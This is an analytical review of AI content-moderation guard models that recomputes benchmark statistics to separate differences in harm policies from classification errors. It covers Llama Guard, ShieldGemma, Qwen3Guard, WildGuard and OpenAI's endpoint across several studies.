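Some guard models read their policy as part of the input, so researchers can change the policy while keeping the model and the texts the same. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 3 on the 1,680 test texts OpenAI released in 2022. They first used the categories Meta had trained the model on, then the detailed definitions that came with OpenAI's texts, and finally those definitions with two examples for each category.

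The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many benign texts Llama Guard flagged. With Meta's categories, it correctly flagged about 423 of the 522 harmful texts (0.81 × 522) and wrongly flagged about 332 of the 1,158 benign ones (423 × 0.44 / 0.56). The same calculation gives the figures in the other rows.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
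|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's categories | 0.56 | 0.81 | 332 (29%) | 99 |
| OpenAI's definitions | 0.62 | 0.75 | 240 (21%) | 131 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 229 (20%) | 115 |

The recall figures don't fit the explanation that policy caused the difference between 29% and 21% and that the remaining 21% are mistakes. A model that switched fully to OpenAI's definitions should match OpenAI's labels better and miss fewer harmful texts, but Llama Guard missed about 31 more.

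The new instructions may have made the model less likely to flag any text, harmful or benign, as a higher threshold would. Recall minus the false-positive rate, a rough measure of how well a classifier separates harmful texts from benign ones, rose only from 52 to 54 percentage points. It reached 58 with the examples. Some of the drop in false positives therefore probably came from the model flagging less overall, so the drop could overstate the effect of policy.

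The test could also understate how much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own categories, and the model may keep applying them after the instructions change, as the general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested did. OpenAI's short definitions also omit some of the exemptions that Markov and colleagues described, such as the one for hate speech quoted in context, so even a model that followed the definitions perfectly might not match OpenAI's labels.

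The examples also make the result harder to interpret, because they show the model how OpenAI's annotators labeled particular cases. An improvement from examples could come from a better understanding of the policy or simply from practice on similar texts. The false-positive rates with and without examples are so close that rounding in the published figures could account for the difference.

Llama Guard 3's initial score is uncertain too. Its F1 score in this experiment was 0.66 before the policy changed and 0.70 with definitions and examples. *LionGuard 2* reports a score of 0.82 for the 8-billion-parameter version on the same OpenAI texts. Mendu and colleagues don't specify which size they used. The difference between 0.66 and 0.82 is four times as large as the improvement from changing the instructions.

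A control would make this kind of experiment more convincing. *Safety-Flag* includes one for four general-purpose models on three test sets, for a total of 12 combinations. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning did not change the direction of the balance between false flags and misses in 11 of the 12. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. Neither edit changed the policy, so researchers who give a guard a new policy should also test it with a reworded version of the old one and subtract the changes caused by rewording alone.

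Mendu and colleagues compared Llama Guard with reference labels, not with another classifier, so their results don't show how many disagreements between classifiers the new policy would remove. To find out, researchers would have to record Llama Guard's verdict on each text under both policies, then count how often the change removed a disagreement with another classifier, such as OpenAI's endpoint, and how often it created one.

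### Judging each classifier by its own policy

Wróbel and colleagues used a more direct method, running several classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users. Whenever any classifier flagged a prompt, two people judged whether it was unsafe under each classifier's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The same prompt could therefore be unsafe under Llama Guard's categories and safe under Bielik Guard's.

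The table gives approximate counts, converted from the percentages in the paper. HerBERT-PL-Guard is another Polish classifier, and Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba.

| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct under its own policy | Wrong under its own policy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
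| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |

Most flags from the multilingual guards were mistakes even under the guards' own policies. Their precision was low partly because few of the prompts were harmful, but the guards also flagged many benign prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 9.3% of all 3,000 prompts, and the 1-billion-parameter version 16.5%. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, which would normally be shares of the benign prompts only, but so few prompts were harmful that the difference is small.

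The annotators judged both sizes of Llama Guard 3 under the same policy. One flagged 537 prompts and the other 323, so they disagreed on at least 214, or 7% of the total. Different definitions can't explain these disagreements, so one of the two models was wrong on each of those prompts.

The counts also limit how far policy can explain the gap between Llama Guard 3 8B and Bielik Guard, because at least two-thirds of their disagreements include an error by Llama Guard under its own policy. If the two flagged no prompts in common, they disagreed on 323 + 85 = 408 prompts, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged 279 of these (68%). If Llama Guard flagged all 85 prompts that Bielik Guard flagged, they disagreed on 238, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged at least 279 − 85 = 194 of those (82%).

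The policies may still have differed on those prompts. Bielik Guard covers vulgar language and Llama Guard doesn't. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged a vulgar prompt and Bielik Guard wrongly passed it, they disagreed because of two mistakes and a difference in policy.

Wróbel and colleagues could use the judgements they already have to work out exactly how many disagreements come from different definitions and how many from mistakes. Every disagreement involves at least one flag, and people judged every flagged prompt under each policy. The paper gives only totals for each classifier and describes separating data quality from policy definitions as an open question.

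The method depends on annotators reading each policy correctly. Llama Guard's category for specialised advice is a good test of this, because chatbot users often ask about health, money and law. If requests for such advice counted as violations, one might expect more than 44 correct flags among 3,000 prompts. Either Llama Guard rarely flagged those requests, or the annotators read the category narrowly and marked some flags as mistakes. The researchers do not report how often the first two annotators agreed.

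An error under a classifier's own policy can also come from a badly chosen threshold. Version 1.0 of the small Bielik Guard model flagged about 110 prompts, of which 67% were unsafe under its policy. The team then corrected the threshold for its crime category without changing the training procedure, and the new version flagged 85 prompts, of which 78% were unsafe.

#### Objections and a public rerun

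Górski and colleagues say they can't compare these results with their own because the prompts are private, the study reports no recall, and each model has different correct answers.

The first objection is serious, because nobody outside the team can check the judgements or use them to separate policy from error. The second matters when choosing a classifier, since one that flags almost nothing can have excellent precision. It matters less for explaining disagreements, because classifiers don't disagree about a prompt they all passed. The third is a drawback of the method but also the reason for using it, because a difference in policy would look like a mistake if all the models were judged against the same correct answers.

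In a rerun that illustrates this problem, Górski and colleagues gave their own classifier, Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard the same public Polish texts and reduced every output to "safe" or "unsafe". On a Polish version of the PolyGuard prompts, HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 score of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 7%, compared with 0.48 and 20% for Bielik Guard. The order was reversed on private prompts.

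Part of the reason is that 43.7% of the PolyGuard prompts are harmful, compared with a few percent of the private ones. Górski and colleagues also point out that the PolyGuard labels follow Llama Guard's categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard learned to predict. Testing classifiers against the same labels favors the one whose policy is closest to those labels.

Another test set, BAN-PL, shows that scoring two classifiers against the same labels can even make the wrong one look at fault. Its "neutral" class contains social media posts that moderators left online. Baszta flagged 85.5% of these posts and Bielik Guard flagged 23.0%, so they disagreed on at least 62.5%. Górski and colleagues treat this as a clear loss for their own model, Baszta. However, they describe the posts as full of profanity, and both classifiers have a category for vulgar language that doesn't require a target. Under those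 definitions, many of Baszta's flags would be correct, and Bielik Guard would have missed many posts it should have flagged.

### A label between safe and unsafe

Alibaba's Qwen team addresses inconsistent policies by having its guard models label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" texts as those whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. A developer can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

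The table shows F1 scores on two sets of prompts, the OpenAI texts from 2022 and Aegis, a test set from NVIDIA.

| Guard model | OpenAI's texts | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| WildGuard | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.8% | 91.4% |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard do better than WildGuard on OpenAI's texts and much worse on Aegis. The Qwen team attributes reversals like this to policy. It describes OpenAI's labels as more permissive than Aegis's, so a guard that suits one set flags too much or too little on the other.

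Qwen3Guard's scores support part of this explanation. Counting one model's "controversial" verdicts differently produces almost the same reversal, without any change to the model. A guard's low score on a test set can therefore reflect where its developer drew the line rather than an inability to tell the texts apart.

The reversal doesn't prove that written definitions caused the differences between the other guards. A guard with a lower threshold would also do well on Aegis and badly on OpenAI's texts. Strict and loose modes work much like two thresholds, except that the model determines in advance which texts fall between them.

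The "controversial" label is hard to treat as a measure of policy disagreement because of how the researchers created it. They split their training data in half and trained models on one half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some models flagged text more readily than others. These models then labelled the other half, and any text on which the stricter and looser models disagreed became "controversial". The researchers then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

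This process never compares two written policies. A controversial text might be one on which reasonable policies differ, such as a quoted slur in a lesson, or one that was hard for the models to classify for some other reason. The report is also inconsistent about which mix of examples makes a model stricter, although the method works as long as the two kinds of model differ.

The third label also raises the guards' reported average scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team reports an average F1 score of 90.0% across seven sets of English prompts, but it used whichever mode scored higher on each set. Strict mode alone averages 86.2% and loose mode 86.3%, both slightly below the 87.0% of a competing guard, PolyGuard-Qwen. A developer without labelled texts can't choose the better mode for each set this way.

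The choice of mode matters less for chatbots' replies. On the seven sets of English replies, the two modes of the 8-billion-parameter model never differ by more than about 6 percentage points, compared with about 15 on the Aegis prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that some test sets label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot can still answer safely, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked at the start. That distinction doesn't apply to a finished news report, but it may still affect the verdict if a researcher submits the report as a user's message.

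In some collections, the middle label covers a large share of the texts. Górski and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model labelled 10,548 of the 23,539 BAN-PL posts (45%) controversial. Counting those posts as unsafe raised the model's false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. The choice of how to count them could create or remove thousands of disagreements with another classifier.

### Harms outside a policy's coverage

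A classifier may miss a harmful text because its guidelines don't cover that type of harm. *Safety-Flag* makes this point in its comparison of four guards on six test sets. ShieldGemma, whose guidelines cover only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, including most of those in BeaverTails, which covers many more types.

Passing an item outside the policy isn't an error under that policy. Let u be the share of harmful items that the policy doesn't cover. Then

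overall miss rate = u × miss rate outside + (1 − u) × miss rate inside.

Suppose 40% of the harmful items fall outside ShieldGemma's guidelines and it passes 95% of them. Those items then account for 38 percentage points of its 50.2% overall miss rate. Its miss rate on the harms it is supposed to detect would be 12.2 / 60, or about 20%.

Those two inputs are invented. The headline miss rates in *Safety-Flag* combine harms inside and outside each policy. The study's conclusion that guards can miss more outside their documented coverage is plausible, and the BeaverTails result supports it. But the 50.2% figure alone doesn't show how much of ShieldGemma's miss rate comes from narrow guidelines and how much from failing to follow them.

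A guard can also flag more benign text because its policy covers more subjects. For example, Llama Guard's rule on specialised advice may explain extra flags on health questions. *Safety-Flag* releases each guard's verdict on every item, so others can find the texts on which the guards disagree and judge them under each guard's policy.

### The gap on news, fiction, medical and educational text

The main comparisons on news, fiction, medical questions and educational text don't separate different definitions from mistakes. AlDahoul and colleagues had no labels for their news articles, Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings, and Choi and colleagues used a single set of harm categories for all the guards. Wróbel and colleagues judged each classifier by its own policy, but on chatbot prompts.

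OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard 3 disagreed on about a fifth of the Newsweek articles, and the flag rates are consistent with two explanations. If both systems followed their policies exactly, all of the disagreement comes from different definitions. If Llama Guard should also have flagged the crime stories that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, nearly all of it comes from Llama Guard's misses.

A fairly small study could settle much of this. Annotators could take 200 randomly chosen articles on which the two classifiers disagreed and record the verdict each policy requires. This would estimate the share of disagreements due to policy to within about 7 percentage points, not including the uncertainty from articles where the policy wording is unclear.

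For fiction, the closest evidence comes from texts that Proebsting and colleagues coded by hand. Their coding suggests that more than half of the supposedly wrong flags from OpenAI's endpoint were correct under OpenAI's definition of violence, while many of Llama Guard's were probably mistakes. But the researchers didn't choose these texts from those the two systems disagreed on.

Mendu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on informational pages. They held the policy constant by also running the prompt they had written for GPT-4o on three other general-purpose models, using the same expert-labelled web pages. The last column assumes, as before, that 167 of the 491 pages are toxic.

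| Model | Precision | Recall | Pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 152 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 121 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 10 |

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 must have disagreed on at least 98 pages, or 20% of the set, and GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model on at least 29%. The models were given the same written policy, so error alone can produce as much disagreement as OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard showed on Newsweek. But the researchers had refined the prompt on GPT-4o and expected the other models to do worse with it. None of the four models is a dedicated guard or a moderation API, so subtracting these figures from the disagreement on news wouldn't show how much of it is due to policy.

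## How labels, test texts and versions shape the results

The same guard model can rank first on one benchmark and near the bottom on another because each benchmark has its own reference labels and its own kind of text. Most benchmarks from 2026 apply one set of labels to every system.

### Familiar labels

*A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardEval, a benchmark that merges older datasets into one scheme of 106 categories, and GGuard, a guard model trained on it. On GuardEval's prompts, GGuard had a macro F1 score (the average of each label's F1 score) of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3.

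GGuard had an advantage because it learned from the same scheme that the test used. An experiment by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, gives a rough idea of how much this helps. They trained the same guard model on three datasets in turn and tested each version on all three. The table shows F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

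| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On every test set, the version trained on that dataset scored highest. Its lead over the other two ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points, averaging about 10. If familiarity with the dataset raised GGuard's score on GuardEval by the same amount, it would account for about half of GGuard's 19-point lead over OpenAI's endpoint, though the share could be as low as 30% or as high as 80%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers calculate F1 differently and the three datasets differ in more than their labels.

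Familiarity could help more on GuardEval, because its scheme includes material that other policies leave out. Its "Needs Caution" category covers content that isn't overtly harmful but requires careful handling. Machlovi and colleagues give discussions of sensitive historical events and some medical topics as examples. If such texts count as unsafe, a classifier that labels a history lesson safe loses points even when its own policy allows it.

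The score of OpenAI's endpoint depends heavily on the test set. Islam and colleagues list its F1 as 61% on ToxicChat, 38% on Aegis 2.0 and 12% on WildGuardMix. WildGuard, a guard model trained on WildGuardMix, covers misinformation and privacy, but OpenAI's policy has no category for either, so some of the endpoint's misses on that dataset are probably correct under OpenAI's policy. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes many guard benchmarks for using ad hoc lists of risks that are not based on an established safety policy.

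### Prompts that sound harmful

OR-Bench and XSTest both test whether a guard flags harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, reports several guards' false-positive rates on both. It also gives flag rates for Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

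| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |

WildGuard wrongly flagged about a seventh as many XSTest prompts as YuFeng-XGuard, but nearly 30 times as many OR-Bench prompts. A developer who chose a guard based on only one of these benchmarks could easily choose the guard that does worse on the other.

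Alibaba also developed YuFeng-XGuard and both Qwen3Guard models. The team ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, so loose mode would have produced lower rates. None of the published XSTest rates is a multiple of 0.4%, although a single pass through the benchmark's 250 safe prompts can only give such multiples. The team may have used a different selection of prompts or averaged several runs.

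The WildChat column is harder to interpret because the flag rate equals the false-positive rate only if every prompt is harmless. The team describes this traffic as benign, but real conversations include some harmful prompts. Even so, YuFeng-XGuard's 0.3% flag rate on OR-Bench would have poorly predicted its 10.3% on WildChat.

Neither benchmark is a good substitute for testing on articles or chapters. A question about killing a computer process contains no violence, so even a policy that covers depictions of violence doesn't apply to it, but that policy does apply to the report of the station stabbing. A classifier with such a policy could pass every safe prompt in XSTest because it has learned that "kill" has several meanings, and still flag every crime report.

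The prompts are also requests, and a guard may treat finished text differently. PolyGuard-Qwen wrongly flagged 3.8% of the XSTest prompts but 21.8% of the XSTest replies. WildGuard's rate fell from 1.1% on the prompts to 0.4% on the replies.

### ShieldGemma's results on TRACE

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, chatbots' answers and the reasoning before those answers. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe texts at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 did the opposite.

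Llama Guard 2 also flagged too many of the benign health prompts in Choi and colleagues' test (36%). But ShieldGemma 9B flagged only 0.3% of them and missed about three-quarters of the harmful prompts. Depending on which of the two studies they had read, someone would conclude that ShieldGemma blocks far too much or hardly anything.

The way Wu and colleagues built their benchmark could be part of the reason. They took the unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a collection of harmful requests that includes many disguised ones, and the safe prompts from WildChat, so the two groups differ in style as well as safety. Three language models labelled every text, and the majority verdict became the reference label. People relabelled a text only if no model in the majority had supported its verdict with a genuine quotation from the text.

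The published scores also suggest that something went wrong with ShieldGemma in this test. Slightly more than half of the prompts were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 70%. ShieldGemma 9B scored 60% and ShieldGemma 2B only 49%. Since both models had higher recall than precision, the 2B model must have flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones to score that low.

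A low threshold alone doesn't explain that result. Lowering the threshold makes a classifier flag more harmful and benign texts, but it should still flag the harmful ones more often if its scores carry any useful information about harm. ShieldGemma 2B can clearly tell some texts apart, because it blocked about 95% of Li and colleagues' high-risk medical queries and 5% of their benign exam questions. The difference on TRACE could have come from the prompt format, the guideline or the way the model's answers were converted into verdicts.

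The results on encoded prompts raise a separate question about the labels. Some S-Eval prompts hide a harmful request in a code such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. On this subset, the two sizes of ShieldGemma had identical F1 scores for prompts, reasoning and answers, in both English and Chinese. The simplest explanation is that both models flagged everything. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so the share of texts labelled unsafe is

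share unsafe = F1 / (2 − F1).

The models' F1 on encoded prompts was 47.3%. If they flagged every one of these prompts, that score implies that 31% were labelled unsafe. The other 69% would have had a "safe" label even though each one concealed a harmful request, perhaps because the labelling models failed to decode them. ShieldGemma's flags on those prompts would then count as false positives, although a person who decoded the text would probably agree with the flags.

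### What an average F1 score hides

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a 2026 comparison that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guard models tested. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The main ranking uses the average F1 across the three test sets, and a separate chart shows the share of safe prompts each model allowed.

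Those two rankings can differ because F1 depends on both misses and false flags. The following table compares two invented guards, using the actual proportions of prompts in ToxicChat (about 7% toxic) and XSTest (44% unsafe).

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 90% | 60% |
| Safe prompts allowed | 95% | 99% |
| F1 on ToxicChat | 70% | 69% |
| F1 on XSTest | 92% | 74% |

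Guard A has a higher F1 score than Guard B on both sets, but it wrongly flags five times as many safe prompts. On ToxicChat, that would mean about 236 false flags, compared with 47 for Guard B.

Real guards show similar reversals. Of the five guards in the earlier table, WildGuard had the lowest average F1 on *PGuard*'s six sets of text prompts (0.81) but flagged the smallest share of WildChat. PolyGuard-Qwen had a higher average F1 (0.83) and flagged almost three times as much of WildChat.

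Artificial Analysis also affects its final scores by giving the three test sets equal weight, which keeps ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts, from dominating the average. XSTest has 450 prompts, so each one has roughly 11 times as much influence on the final score as a ToxicChat prompt. This weighting benefits guards that handle harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts well.

The guards also used different policies. OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard used their own, but Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, explicitly allowing harmless educational, fictional and news content. If ShieldGemma allows more safe prompts than Llama Guard in this comparison, that permission could be the reason. A developer who runs ShieldGemma with Google's original guidelines may get different results.

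Other rankings leave false positives out of their main measure. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tests 14 guards on 79,331 texts and treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. A guard that flagged every text would come first in a ranking by recall.

### High agreement with a modest kappa

Agreement figures depend just as much on the texts. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on 1,175 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The two agreed on 98.3% of the replies, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65.

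Chatbots refused most of these requests, so nearly all the replies were harmless and two classifiers that rarely flagged anything would agree most of the time by chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

e = (0.983 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.95.

In the published counts, WildGuard and GPT-5.2 disagreed on about 20 replies, and WildGuard alone flagged only two of them. A kappa of 0.65 implies that both models flagged about 19 others. They therefore agreed on only about half of the roughly 39 replies that at least one of them flagged.

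On a different sample of 290 replies, chosen to include more borderline cases, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. The classifiers were the same, so the measured agreement between WildGuard and GPT-5.2 depends on the sample.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 2B and WildGuard on chatbots' answers to harmful questions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. The models' overall flag rates were fairly close, but there were large differences by subject.

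| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All 20 subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

Google's guidelines for ShieldGemma don't cover fraud, so the model's near-zero flag rate on fraud is probably correct under those guidelines. On assault and chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged at least twice as many answers as Llama Guard. These differences largely cancel out in the overall rates.

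The kappa implies that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard disagreed on about 14% of the answers. Their overall flag rates differ by only 2.8 percentage points, but the gaps on the 20 individual subjects add up to a minimum disagreement of about 9.6%. At least two-thirds of their disagreement therefore comes from one guard flagging more answers than the other on a particular subject. Different policies or different thresholds for each subject could produce this pattern.

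Both studies measured agreement on chatbots' replies to harmful requests. Clinical notes and crime novels differ from those replies in content and would have different flag rates, so these kappas can't be used to estimate agreement on benign documents.

### Repeating the comparisons

A hosted service can change or disappear after a study ends. The table compares what several studies tested with what was available in late 2026.

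| Study | Tested | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahomed and colleagues (television) | Older OpenAI model | Retired |
| Proebsting and colleagues (plot summaries) | Older OpenAI model, Perspective, first Llama Guard | OpenAI model retired, Perspective closing, newer Llama Guard available |
| Hartmann and colleagues (hate speech) | Older OpenAI model, Perspective | OpenAI model retired, Perspective closing |
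| AlDahoul and colleagues (news) | omni-moderation-latest, Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI name still in use, newer Llama Guard available |
| Machlovi and colleagues (GuardEval) | omni-moderation-2024-09-26, Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI version still current, newer Llama Guard available |
| Artificial Analysis (three prompt sets) | omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3 and 4, ShieldGemma 9B | Close to the current versions |

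The news comparison is the most relevant of these to a developer who uses OpenAI's current endpoint, although it doesn't include Llama Guard 4.

The name omni-moderation-latest refers to whichever version OpenAI chooses, so OpenAI can switch models without developers changing their programs. Recording the date-stamped name, as Machlovi and colleagues did, removes some of the uncertainty about which model was used, but it doesn't guarantee that the thresholds stay fixed. The two estimates of the older model's violence threshold differed slightly, though that could be because the threshold is hard to estimate.

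Scores can also vary without any update, as they did in the television audit. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark once and caution that another run could give different results, because chatbots don't always produce the same answer. Artificial Analysis removed most of this variation in the language models it ran by having them choose the most likely word every time, a setting OpenAI's endpoint doesn't have.

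Guard models with open weights are easier to retest. The Qwen team measured WildGuard's F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test texts at 72.1%, and *PGuard* gives 72.4%. But published F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on the same texts differ much more, so researchers need the exact prompt, policy and threshold as well as the weights.

They also need the verdict on each text. *Safety-Flag* releases them, but most of the comparisons give only totals. Once a service is retired, nobody can rerun it to get the missing verdicts.

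### From flags to blocked text

A false-positive rate from a benchmark doesn't tell a company how much harmless text it will block. That also depends on how common each kind of text is and on what the company does with a flag:

share of traffic wrongly blocked = sum over kinds of text (share of traffic × false-positive rate × share of false flags that lead to a block).

Suppose that 2% of the messages to a chatbot are pasted news articles, and that OpenAI's endpoint flags 29% of those articles as violence, as it did in AlDahoul and colleagues' collection. If all the articles are benign, the endpoint flags benign news in 0.58% of the chatbot's messages. On a news app that shows only such articles, the share would be 29%. The flags would not block any articles if the chatbot or app only recorded them.

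The source of the prompts can affect the flag rate more than the choice of guard does. PolyGuard-Qwen flagged 15.0% of WildChat's prompts, about 27 times its rate of 0.6% on Alpaca's instructions. On WildChat, the highest rate among the five guards was less than three times the lowest.

A second check can also remove many false flags before anything is blocked. In one test, the *PGuard* team ran its own guard on chatbot replies to Alpaca's instructions, and it flagged 0.215% of them. A slower guard model then reviewed only the flagged replies, which reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, or 16 replies. These figures imply that the first guard flagged about 61 replies and the second released about 45 of them.
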